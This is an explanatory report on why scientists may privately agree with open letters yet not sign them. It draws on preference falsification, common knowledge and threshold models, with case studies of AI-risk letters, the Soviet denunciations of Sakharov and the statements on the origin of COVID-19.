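# Why scientists who privately agree decline to sign public statements

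## What a signature shows about what a scientist believes

Scientists often try to influence policy by signing public statements, which are open letters, petitions, pledges or declarations that organisers publish with a list of signatories. Physicists have signed statements about nuclear weapons, climate researchers about emissions, virologists about the origin of COVID-19, and computer scientists about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The list of signatories is an unreliable guide to what a field thinks, partly because some scientists who agree with a statement do not sign it. Newspapers still report the number of names and pick out the famous ones, and readers take the list as a rough guide to the field's views.

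Scientists may decline to sign a statement they privately agree with for several reasons. They may expect to lose standing, funding or work by being linked to a view (reputational risk). Under social pressure, people sometimes express a view that differs from their private one, which the economist Timur Kuran named preference falsification. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group misjudge what most of the others privately think, so a scientist may wrongly feel alone. Others have nothing to fear and refuse on principle, because they dislike the wording or think that scientists should not campaign. A missing signature doesn't show which of these reasons applies, or whether the scientist disagreed with the statement or never read the email.

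### Belief, conversation, public speech and signature

A scientist's private opinion is what they would say if no one could link the answer to them. They may tell colleagues something different over lunch, and a journalist something different again. A signature is more limited than any of these because the signer accepts wording and timing chosen by someone else.

The absence of a signature can be a poor guide to what a scientist believes, as the case of the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton shows. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton did not sign it, as Fortune (2023) reported when he left his job at Google a few weeks later. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, he retired so that he could discuss AI safety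 "without having to worry about how it interacts with Google's business". That suggests his employment kept his name off the letter. But *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) also quoted Hinton calling a pause "utterly unrealistic", in the same week that he called AI an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects). He had already left Google by then, so concern for the company cannot be the whole reason he did not sign. He later told Zhao (2025) that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his exit so that he could speak freely.

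Hinton did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023. In October 2025 he signed another statement, which SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) describes as urging a halt to work on artificial general intelligence. Anyone who used only the March 2023 list to identify worried scientists would have missed one of the most worried people in the field.

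A scientist may or may not agree with a statement, and may or may not sign it, which makes four combinations. Three of the examples below concern the pause letter. Two of those come from *Why They're Worried*, for which Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the letter's early signatories and heard back from 37.

- Agrees and signs: Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought that taking a step back would be "a particularly wise decision".
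- Agrees and does not sign: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the letter a step in the right direction and was glad that others were signing, but kept his own name off it, as *On the FLI Open Letter* recounts.
- Disagrees and signs: Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".
- Disagrees and does not sign: a researcher who thinks the danger exaggerated deletes the invitation.

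From outside, the second and fourth cases look identical.

Vardi was not an isolated case. Another signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and an anonymous one had not read the whole letter. Almost none of the people who replied to Struckman and Kupiec had much hope of a pause when they signed. They wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot show what share of the letter's signatories thought this way, but it shows that some did.

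A larger survey suggests that signatories usually agree with a statement in part and rarely disagree with it outright. In 2019, 854 scientists signed a commentary in *Nature* that called for an end to "statistical significance", the habit of sorting results into real and not real by a fixed cut-off. For *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) sent all of them an anonymous questionnaire, and 248 (29%) answered. Of these, 15% agreed with every word, 78% agreed with the majority or the large majority of the text, and 1% agreed with a minority of it. About 17% had signed based on a summary. Hardwicke and Ioannidis also checked the latest quantitative article from 2018 by each of 100 randomly chosen signatories. Forty-three of these articles used the phrase "statistical significance", though some of the signatories may have changed their minds since then or given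 way to an editor.

A signature is fair evidence that someone accepts the gist of a text, but weak evidence that they accept any particular line. Organisers draft with this in mind. The *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so a signatory can hardly have overlooked the main point. Careful drafting can also attract more signatures while making each one weaker evidence of what the signatory fears. When employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 about preparing to control the pace of AI development, the blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the wording let people join without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

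### The missing denominator

A list of signatories doesn't show what share of a field supports a statement. To work that out, a reader would have to know whom the organisers asked, who never saw the text, and who refused and why. Organisers rarely publish any of this. The Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before the pause letter appeared, and the total number of signatures later passed 50,000, but the list doesn't include refusals. The reach of the *Nature* commentary is even harder to determine. Its signatories were recruited by email, on Twitter and through an open call, *Abandon/Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and nobody can say how many people read the post and didn't sign. Hardwicke and Ioannidis warn that the signatories may not represent even the scientists who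 supported the commentary, since some supporters had no chance to sign or did not wish to.

Checking signatures can confirm who signed a statement, but not how many people had the chance to sign it. The pause letter drew complaints about fake signatures, and its organisers stopped adding names while they dealt with the problem. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory of its own statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

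Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 agree with a statement. The organisers ask 100 people to sign and 30 do. Assume, generously, that all 30 signers agree. Then 370 researchers agree and have not signed. How many of them turned down a request depends on whom the organisers happened to ask:

| Whom the organisers asked | Agree, among the 100 | Agree but did not sign when asked | Agree but received no request |
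| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A group with few sympathisers | 30 | 0 | 370 |
| A random draw from the field | about 40 | about 10 | about 360 |
| Sympathisers only | 100 | 70 | 300 |

The bottom row gives the most support to fear as an explanation, but even there only 70 of the 370 scientists who agreed and did not sign had a chance to refuse. In the top row nobody is reluctant, and the published list is the same.

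A newspaper reader knows less than this, because they see only the 30 names. If the signers meant it, at least 3% of the field agrees, but the share could be as high as 100%, since most people may never have got the email. It helps a little to learn that the organisers asked 100 people, so 30% of those asked signed. If those 100 were chosen at random, about 30% of the field would sign if asked, which is still not the share that agrees (40% in this example). The 70 who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy, disliked a sentence or feared their dean.

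Comparing the number of signatures on opposing letters doesn't reliably show which view more scientists hold. A letter with 60 signatures has twice as many as a rival with 30, but if its organisers had to ask 600 people, only one in ten agreed to sign.

### Self-censorship, second-order belief and common knowledge

Self-censorship means withholding one's view without stating a false one. A scientist who lets an invitation to sign lapse for fear of a colleague's reaction is self-censoring, but one who never received the invitation is not, nor is one who refuses to sign and then publishes the same opinion in an essay. Cook and Heilmann (2010), in *Censorship and two types of self-censorship*, distinguish restraint in response to a public censor from restraint where no such censor exists. Staying silent because of an employer's rule on talking to the press would be an example of the first, and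 staying silent because of one's own sense of what is appropriate would be an example of the second. Both kinds can keep a scientist from signing, but lifting the rule would end only the first.

Whether people speak also depends on their second-order beliefs, which are their beliefs about what other people believe. Researchers measure these by asking people for their own view and then for their estimate of everyone else's. For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed 6,119 Americans. Between 66% and 80% supported major climate policies, but on average people guessed that only 37–43% did. Experts also misjudge their peers' views. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* found that Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors' forecasts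 of future climate outcomes correlated strongly with what they thought their peers would forecast (0.55 to 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those whose forecasts were at either extreme tended to think they were close to the average.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) has the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else does. One student then says so aloud. No one has learned anything new about the instructor, but now each knows that the rest know. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, put the idea formally. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ", E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on. Common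 knowledge, Cφ, is the whole endless series at once:

Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses's main illustration is a puzzle about muddy children. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which both already know. He then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. The first time, both say no. Alice can now reason that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded that he was the muddy one, and said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and the second time both say yes. Without the announcement they would have kept saying no forever, because Alice could not be sure that Bob knew there was any mud. Halpern and Moses note that telling each child separately and in secret "would have been of no help at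 all".

Private conversations among scientists have the same limit. When two worried researchers confide in each other, each learns about only one colleague. Even if all 400 sympathisers in the example above had several such talks, none of them would know how far the worry had spread, or whether the others knew. When a signed statement appears in a newspaper that the whole field reads, each reader can see who signed and assume that colleagues, deans and journalists have seen it too. The Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it published its 2023 statement partly to create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns.

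Experiments support the idea that publicity matters in this way. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) had people decide whether to attempt a risky joint venture that would pay only if their partner attempted it too. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10% took the risk when they had learned of the payoff privately, just under half when they also knew something of what their partner knew, and about 90% when the information was common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) showed 57 people cartoons of two security guards who see a coffee spill. When the guards stood in plain view of each other, 89.5% of viewers accepted that each guard knew that the other knew, and so on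 to any depth. When each guard saw the spill from behind a bookshelf, 17.5% did. Neither experiment put anyone's career at risk, so these studies support the mechanism but don't show how many scientists a statement would prompt to speak openly.

A public statement makes it common knowledge who signed, but it does not reveal what the others think, and a short list may do harm. If a field expected hundreds of names and thirty appear, everyone can see that everyone else has seen only thirty, and few will ask how many people were asked to sign.

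### What it takes to show hidden agreement

Showing that scientists agree in private but stay silent requires measures of private opinion and public expression that use the same question, and evidence of why the two differ.

Without a measure of private opinion, people can interpret a missing signature however they like. Campaigners can assume that scientists who didn't sign agree but are afraid to say so, while opponents can assume they are afraid to voice doubts, and pressure can hide either view. Measures of public expression have to cover more than one list of signatures, because a person missing from it may have said the same thing in print. The private and public questions also have to match, because people can accept a worry and reject the remedy, as Hinton did in 2023. In July 1945, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory faced both a petition and a poll about using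 the atomic bomb, but the questions were different. A gap between private opinion and public expression does not by itself show whether scientists declined to sign out of fear or because they dislike petitions.

What people say in public sometimes differs little from what they privately believe. *In Search of Self-Censorship* cites a 2017 study of Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, where one might expect people to lie to pollsters. The study used a list experiment, in which people report how many items on a list they support but not which ones. The researchers found little falsification and concluded that Putin's approval ratings largely reflected what Russians thought.

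*Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) comes close to meeting all four requirements. The researchers invited 4,603 professors to an anonymous survey about ten contentious claims, for instance that evolution explains some psychological differences between men and women. For each claim, the professors rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true or false, and then how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about it in a professional setting. Those more confident that the claims were true reported more self-censorship, so a listener at a conference might well overestimate how many psychologists reject them. The survey measured private belief directly, and both ratings concerned the same ten claims. It also gathered evidence about reasons. The professors rated their risk of consequences ranging from ostracism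 to dismissal, and almost all of them worried about social sanctions. But only 470 people, about one in ten, answered, and those who self-censor most may have avoided the survey too. The measure of public expression is also weak, because it relies on how reluctant the professors said they would feel, and the study did not observe whether they actually kept quiet.

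## Preference falsification: stating a view one does not hold

The psychology professors who admitted keeping quiet about contentious claims were censoring themselves. A professor who believed one of those claims but told a conference audience that it was false would be going further and falsifying a preference. Kuran (1987), in *Chameleon voters and public choice*, imagined a society that chooses its policies by open voting. Each person's private preference is the one they would express in a secret ballot. Pressure groups compete for support, and people get some satisfaction from being honest. People falsify their preferences when the benefits outweigh that satisfaction, so a policy that few privately want can attract strong public support.

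Economists often infer what people want from what they do. Kuran (2008) points out in *Private and Public Preferences* that a person who joins a riot against the government shows only that they would rather riot than not. They may or may not want the government to fall. In the same way, a scientist who signs an open letter shows only that they would rather sign it than not.

### The choice as a formula

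In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran divides the benefit a person gets from a public stance into three parts. Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, illustrates them with someone choosing a position between 0 and 100. Intrinsic utility comes from the outcome, which this person would most like to be 30. Expressive utility comes from being true to oneself, and Kuran assumes it also peaks at 30. Reputational utility comes from how other people respond, and here it peaks at 70. Someone who cares little for reputation may say 30, someone who cares about little else will say 70, and most people will pick a number in between.

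Write x for the private preference and y for the one the person declares. The value of declaring y is then

V(y | x) = I(y) + R(y) + N(y | x)

where I(y) is the intrinsic utility of whatever outcome follows once the person has declared y, R(y) is the reputational utility of being known for y, and N(y | x) is the expressive utility, which shrinks as y moves away from x. Preference falsification means choosing a y that differs from x for the sake of R.

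*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) drops the first term, a person's influence on the outcome, because one person's stance hardly changes what happens to a whole country. That is reasonable for the ten-thousandth name on a petition, but less so for a Nobel laureate whose name will be in the headline. Rasmusen objects that people in small groups do hope to sway the decision, and may exaggerate or play down their views to do so. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter who mainly wanted attention seem to have done this. Unless someone pressured them, this was a tactic rather than preference falsification.

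In the 1989 model, people can publicly take one of two sides, 0 or 1, and the reputational reward for supporting a side grows with its number of supporters. A person therefore has to guess how many others will be on each side, so the choice depends partly on second-order beliefs.

In this example with made-up numbers, side 1 backs a statement and side 0 opposes it. Anyone who joins a side gains one point of reputation for every 10% of colleagues on it, and one point of integrity for every 0.1 by which their declared position is closer to their private one.

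| Private position | Expected share backing the statement | Points for backing it | Points for opposing it | What the scientist does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (mostly in favour) | 10% | 1 + 8 = 9 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Opposes it, against their own view |
| 0.8 (mostly in favour) | 30% | 3 + 8 = 11 | 7 + 2 = 9 | Backs it |
| 0.3 (mostly against) | 60% | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 7 = 11 | Opposes it |
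| 0.3 (mostly against) | 80% | 8 + 3 = 11 | 2 + 7 = 9 | Backs it, against their own view |

Social pressure leads people to hide their views when the other side looks likely to win. People with stronger private views hold out longer because they find it harder to pretend. Kuran uses this difference to explain why the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once in 1978–79, and why some stood by him at great risk to themselves even after he fell.

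In his model, Kuran assumes for simplicity that everyone declares for one side or the other, but a scientist invited to sign an open letter can ignore the email. Ignoring it involves no lie, and it doesn't harm their reputation if nobody knows who was invited. Most scientists who agree with a statement but don't sign it are therefore probably not falsifying their preferences. Falsification becomes more likely when someone asks them directly, or when people would notice that their name was missing.

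### Knowledge falsification

People who pretend to want something usually have to give reasons for it, and may have to invent them. In *A Conspiracy of Silence* (2020), an episode of the podcast Hidden Brain, Kuran explained that preference falsification disguises a person's preference and "also the information that underlies that preference". He calls it knowledge falsification when people misrepresent what they know because of social pressure.

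Preference falsification matters more among scientists than among most people, because the public mainly asks scientists what is true. Suppose a toxicologist privately thinks a pesticide is harmful, but works in a department that the manufacturer funds. If she says only that she opposes a ban, listeners can put that down to her politics, but if she adds that the evidence of harm is weak, they will probably believe her, and so may the students who will one day replace her. Kuran argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that when people keep certain facts out of public discussion for long enough, the next generation never learns them and sincerely supports what its elders only claimed to support.

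Knowledge falsification is hard to prove. A scientist who sounds unsure in private and certain in public may be lying in public, but may also have seen new data in between. This possibility complicates the interpretation of virologists' private messages about the origin of COVID-19. People's own reports of misrepresenting themselves can also be unreliable. Econlib reported in 2025 that, in confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. More than 80% said they had handed in classwork that misrepresented their views to please a professor. One reader couldn't find the original study, and suspected that students who alter essays to please professors might also alter their answers to please an interviewer with an obvious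 point of view.

### Thresholds and cascades

In the table above, the scientist at 0.8 switches sides once they expect more than 20% of their colleagues to back the statement. That switching point is their threshold. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a general model of thresholds in 1978. Its central result, according to *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (Slee, 2012), is that very small differences in how thresholds are spread across a group can lead to very different outcomes.

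In a hypothetical group of 100 scientists, everyone privately agrees with a statement and can see who has already spoken up for it. Each scientist has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one scientist at each. The scientist with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Two have now spoken, so the scientist with a threshold of 2 joins them, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

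Without the scientist whose threshold is 1, the first scientist still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. A journalist would now report a lone eccentric instead of a unanimous field. Yet the remaining 99 scientists agree with the statement as much as they did before, and the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to just under 50.

Even when everyone in a field has had the chance to sign a statement, the number of signatures is a poor guide to how many scientists agree with it. The number can also overstate agreement, because someone who signs only after 99 colleagues have might just as easily be a doubter who doesn't want to be the only one missing.

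In one example from Kuran's 1989 model, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) favours the opposition as strongly as possible, yet nobody supports it publicly because everyone expects everyone else to stay loyal. If people came to expect slightly more than 15% to support the opposition publicly, they would start to switch, and the switching would continue until everyone publicly supported it. Growing private discontent can make such a cascade possible but cannot start one on its own.

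The drawback of thresholds is that they can explain any outcome after the fact. Someone can attribute 1,000 signatures to a cascade and three signatures to hidden support that was never triggered. Kuran accepts that cascades are unpredictable. He told Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that dozens of people had set themselves on fire before the Tunisian street vendor whose self-immolation set off the Arab Spring.

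Testimony given after a cascade doesn't establish who had been hiding their real views. Kuran told Hidden Brain about a *New York Times* reporter who went to Prague after the fall of communism to see how the Communists were faring, and couldn't find any. People who had built careers in the party now said they had only been playing along. Some of them surely had been, but the fall of communism gave all of them a new reason to say so.

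### A laboratory test at UC Irvine

Because it is difficult to find out what people privately think, Duffy and Lafky (2018), in *Living a Lie*, paid participants to prefer one option over another. They put 288 students at the University of California, Irvine, into 24 groups of 12. In each of 20 rounds, every student chose X or Y, and the group then saw how many had chosen each. All the students privately preferred X at the start, then switched one at a time to preferring Y until all of them did.

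A student who chose in line with their own preference earned $9 times the share of the group that made the same choice. For a student who chose against it, the $9 became $3 in half of the groups and $6.43 in the other half, so conforming paid better there. Each group played the whole game twice, and the researchers paid each student for one randomly chosen round of each game.

When the incentive to conform was weak, all 12 groups moved from X to Y, and about 10% of choices went against the chooser's own preference. When the incentive was strong, 24–31% of choices did, and 10 of the 12 groups eventually moved to Y, later but more abruptly than the groups with the weak incentive. The other two kept choosing X almost unanimously in both games, even after every member had come to prefer Y. Each member was earning $6.43 a round and would have earned $9 if everyone had switched, but a student who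 switched alone would have earned 75 cents.

Duffy and Lafky describe what happened in the two stuck groups as extreme pluralistic ignorance, but that doesn't fit one of them very well. In half of the groups, including this one, preferences changed on a fixed timetable that the researchers explained to everyone at the start, so any student could work out that all 12 preferred Y from round 13 onwards. They still couldn't be sure that the others would switch to Y when they did. If scientists are in a similar position, a survey showing that most of a field agrees with a statement may not persuade anyone to be the first to sign it.

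The experiment shows that a group can keep up a public position that none of its members prefers. We can't infer from it how often this happens among scientists, because they have to face their colleagues afterwards and, unlike these students, can decline to choose. Even the laboratory rate, two of the 12 groups under strong pressure, is very uncertain because the sample is so small.

### How it differs from silence, persuasion and politeness

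Kuran told Hidden Brain that preference falsification is broader than self-censorship because it can involve arguing for the side one disagrees with. He gave an example from his time at the University of Southern California, when the economics department was under pressure to hire more women. Several members said privately that deciding in advance to hire a woman might mean sacrificing quality, but nobody raised this in the department meeting. By the definitions in this report, those members were censoring themselves. Anyone who spoke in favour of the plan while privately opposing it was falsifying a preference.

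Preference falsification may look the same from outside as a sincere change of mind. Rasmusen recounts an experiment, which Kuran cites, in which the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which lines were the same length. The answer was obvious, but when Asch's confederates gave a wrong answer first, 32% of the real subjects repeated it. Some may have known it was wrong and wanted to fit in, while others may have started to doubt their own eyes, and we can't distinguish between them from their spoken answers alone.

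Politeness is harder to separate from preference falsification. Duffy and Lafky write that Kuran excludes white lies, because a person who falsifies a preference must lose something by it and must do it out of a wish to conform. A guest who praises a bad dinner to spare the cook's feelings would not count. Yet Kuran's first example on Hidden Brain was a group of friends who, trying to be cooperative, all agree to watch a film that few or none of them want to see. The difference seems to be that these friends are conforming to what they think the group wants. A scientist who signs a colleague's petition as a favour is more like the dinner guest.

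Kuran's theory is most often confused with the spiral of silence, which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in the 1970s. She argued that people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions seem popular and go quiet when their own seems unpopular. Their silence makes the opinion look even less popular, which silences more people. Kuran's model has a similar feedback loop, but in it people claim to hold the popular view, and the loop can suddenly reverse.

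Researchers have tested the spiral of silence many times, and the average effect is small. Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018), in *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, pooled 66 studies and found a correlation of about 0.10 between believing that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. Carroll Glynn and colleagues (1997) had earlier pooled 17 studies and found a correlation of about 0.05. A correlation of 0.10 means perceived support accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak. Much of this research is about ordinary citizens in political conversations, often hypothetical ones. The effect could be larger in a small scientific field, where the people one disagrees with also review one's grant applications. Still, these results are a reason to doubt that feeling outnumbered alone is enough to keep many scientists quiet.

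### Signing without agreeing: the letter against Sakharov

Preference falsification can also lead scientists to sign statements they disagree with. On 28 August 1973, Soviet newspapers began to print a letter in which 40 members of the USSR Academy of Sciences condemned their colleague Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later campaigned for human rights. According to *About Sakharov, Dec ’73 (30.11)* (2016), in the online edition of the Chronicle of Current Events, an underground bulletin from the time, they accused him of speaking against détente and said that his activity "discredits the honour and dignity of a Soviet scientist". The signatories included Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research that led to the laser, and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory where Sakharov had worked. Over the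 following week, newspapers printed more denunciations daily, under headlines like "A Rebuff to the Slanderer".

Some Soviet scientists refused to join in condemning Sakharov. *Pyotr Kapitza, octogenarian dissident* (Spruch, 1979) describes a Pugwash conference, one of a series of international scientists' meetings on arms control, at which four of the five Soviet academicians present signed a condemnation of him. The fifth, the physicist Pyotr Kapitza, refused. The physicist Valentin Turchin defended Sakharov in an open letter on 1 September 1973, and the mathematician Igor Shafarevich, a corresponding member of the Academy, spoke up for him a few days later. *Sakharov's Friends & Foes, Dec '75 (38.1)* (Chronicle of Current Events, 2016) reports that when 72 members of the Academy signed a new declaration in October 1975, their colleague Veniamin Levich wrote to ask what could have made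 them sign "a document so far removed from truth and justice".

The refusals show that signing was not strictly compulsory, at least for someone as eminent as Kapitza or as brave as Turchin, but they don't show that the people who signed were insincere. Sakharov had told reporters that détente on Soviet terms would be dangerous unless the country also became more democratic, and a loyal Soviet physicist could honestly have found that outrageous. Sakharov seems to have thought that many signatories had acted against their consciences, since he called the campaign "cruel in its effects on its participants", but that was his impression and not a record of what they privately believed. Given the pressure, the case is a likely example of preference falsification, but to establish it a historian would need letters, diaries or remarks from the time for individual signatories.

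A signature's value as evidence of what someone thinks depends on whether signing or refusing is the safer choice. When a government is collecting the names, signing is safe and reveals little, while a refusal is strong evidence. The reverse is true of a letter that annoys the signer's employer. The signers' private reservations did not help the people the campaign harmed. Sixteen political prisoners in the Perm labour camps wrote that the names on these protests made it easier for their jailers to torment them.

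### Whether there is a fixed private opinion to hide

The main objection to Kuran's theory is that people may not have a settled private opinion for pressure to conceal. Kuran takes private preferences as given in his 1989 model, but Rasmusen asks what happens if people learn what they want from each other. A party in a Korean restaurant may let one person choose the dishes because the others trust that person's judgement, not because they want to be liked. Scientists often do this with questions outside their own specialism. An oceanographer who signs a letter about gene editing because geneticists she respects have signed it is relying on their judgement without concealing a different view of her own.

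In a survey described in Kuran's own book, 46% of white Americans used the word "irresponsible" when asked for their opinion of black people after a question about affirmative action, compared with 23% when the questions came in the opposite order. Since the order of the questions doubled the share who gave this answer, some of those people were probably making up their minds as they spoke.

Kuran can answer the first point fairly easily. He accepts in the 1995 book that people form their private preferences partly from what they hear in public, and that these preferences change. Preference falsification requires only that someone's public stance differ from their private opinion at that moment. The oceanographer's stance matches her opinion, so she is not falsifying her preferences.

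Question order is a harder problem, because if it changes people's answers, a private opinion may have no single value. Researchers can partly deal with this by asking two randomly chosen groups the same questions in the same order, with one group answering by name and the other anonymously. Since wording and order are the same for both, the difference between the groups is a fair estimate of how much people alter their answers when others can see them. The share of the anonymous group who agree would still depend on the wording and order of the questions.

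## Pandemic researchers and the origin of COVID-19

The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 is one of the few in which outsiders can compare scientists' public statements with what they wrote to each other at the time. Experts also answered an anonymous survey on the same question four years later.

Scientists have proposed two main explanations for the origin of COVID-19. One is a natural zoonosis, in which the virus passed from an animal to a person, perhaps through the wildlife trade. The other is a research-related accident, in which it escaped from a laboratory. Suspicion fell on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak began. Researchers could have engineered the virus that escaped, it could have changed while they grew it in cells or animals, or an unmodified sample could have infected a staff member. A scientist can reject engineering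 and still take the other possibilities seriously, so it matters exactly what each statement denied.

### The *Lancet* statement and the names left off it

On 19 February 2020 *The Lancet* published a statement by 27 scientists in support of colleagues in China. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses.

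Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, did not sign the statement. In an email on 6 February, Daszak told him that he and the virologist Linfa Wang thought all three of them should stay off it so that it would have "some distance from us". Baric agreed, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Ralph Baric warned COVID statement could be used for 'nefarious purposes'*, replying, "Otherwise it looks self-serving and we lose impact." Daszak later signed anyway. Baric and Wang left their names off because they wanted the statement to succeed, but the published list of signatories did not show this.

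Baric may not have agreed with every word. On 28 January he had given a presentation to advisers to US intelligence, and its section on accidental release discussed the Wuhan institute's work. He evidently didn't regard accidental release as a conspiracy theory, though he may not have thought it likely. Someone had also asked him to publicly rebut a rumour that a hybrid virus from his own laboratory had caused the outbreak. He was sure the rumour was false, but he worried that others might use his rebuttal for "nefarious purposes to shift blame", and he mentioned receiving "a few concerning, if not threatening, emails".

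The statement put pressure on people who suspected a laboratory accident. Nikolai Petrovsky, an Australian vaccine researcher, told InSight+ that he found it infuriating because "it looked to be pointing at people like us".

Another commentary from the same month shows how scientists can keep a doubt out of print without contradicting it. Its lead author, Shan-Lu Liu, wrote to his colleagues on 16 February that "we cannot rule out the possibility" of a leak. The working title said there was no evidence of a laboratory origin, and Liu proposed limiting it to engineering. The published title, "No credible evidence supporting claims of the laboratory engineering of SARS-CoV-2", was consistent with his private view, but anyone who read it as ruling out all laboratory accidents would have misunderstood what he thought.

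### What the "Proximal Origin" authors told each other

"The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" appeared online on 16 February 2020, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 17 March. Its five authors concluded that nobody had purposefully manipulated the virus and wrote, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". They also wrote that it was then impossible to prove or disprove the other theories they discussed, but officials and journalists mostly repeated the sentence about laboratory scenarios.

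Four of the authors, Kristian Andersen, Edward Holmes, Robert Garry and Andrew Rambaut, had been discussing the virus on the messaging service Slack. House Republicans released some of their messages in July 2023, apparently by accident (The Intercept, 2023). Senator Rand Paul, a Republican who has long accused health officials of hiding a laboratory leak, released more in July 2026.

At the start of February 2020 the authors took a laboratory origin seriously. According to the Office of Senator Rand Paul's *Featured Files* (2026), Anthony Fauci, then the leading US government expert on infectious disease, wrote in his diary that about half the scientists on an early call thought the virus looked "constructed". Much of their concern was about the furin cleavage site, a short insertion in the virus's spike protein that helps it enter human cells. No close relative found in nature has one at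 that spot.

In a message from that period, quoted by Fox News, Rambaut predicted an uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. Since there was no evidence of engineering, he suggested the group say publicly that "we cannot possibly distinguish between natural evolution and escape" and that they were content to ascribe the virus to a natural process. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier, who commented on the manuscript, wanted it to leave out accidental release. In *'Delete From the Deleted File'*, Kopp quotes him warning of "new biosafety discussions that would unnecessarily obstruct" work on viruses.

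The messages written after publication are more mixed than either side's summaries suggest. In *We Just Need to Re-Convince Ourselves It's Coincidence*, Pielke gives many of them with their dates and argues that the authors never believed their paper.

- On 6 May 2020 Holmes heard that a newspaper planned to say he was in China's pay. He told the others it was ironic, since they had been among the first to raise a laboratory escape, "although I obviously can't say that". Andersen replied that their conclusions were "solid" and stuck "100% to the science".
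- On 12 May Andersen wrote: "I'm starting to worry about cell culture again". Experiments had shown furin sites appearing and disappearing in viruses grown in laboratory cells.
- On 11 June he wrote of "smoking(ish) guns" and said they couldn't rule out that somebody had put the site in. Of the paper's claim that there was "no way", he said: "I have less confidence in that statement at this stage". Andersen put the odds of a laboratory origin at 30%. Holmes said 20%, then 10%.
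- On 21 September 2021, after the leak of a 2018 grant proposal to insert furin sites into bat coronaviruses, Rambaut wrote: "We just need to re-convince ourselves it is coincidence." He also advised the others to "stay off email".

### Overstatement or a change of mind

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Slack Messages Reveal Proximal Origin Authors Privately Doubted the Science* directly contrasts the June odds with the paper. But the authors gave those odds 12 weeks after the paper appeared, in response to findings that were new to them. A 30% estimate in June is compatible with a 30% estimate in March, which would mean that Andersen had expressed more certainty in the paper than he had, or with a 3% estimate in March that he later revised.

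Andersen told Congress in July 2023 that by the time the final version appeared he "no longer believed that a 'culturing' scenario was plausible". The wording of his messages gives this some support. Worrying "again" implies having stopped, and "less confidence" implies having once had more. Rambaut's need to "re-convince" himself implies that he had been convinced before. None of them had any obvious reason to choose those words for effect when writing to three co-authors.

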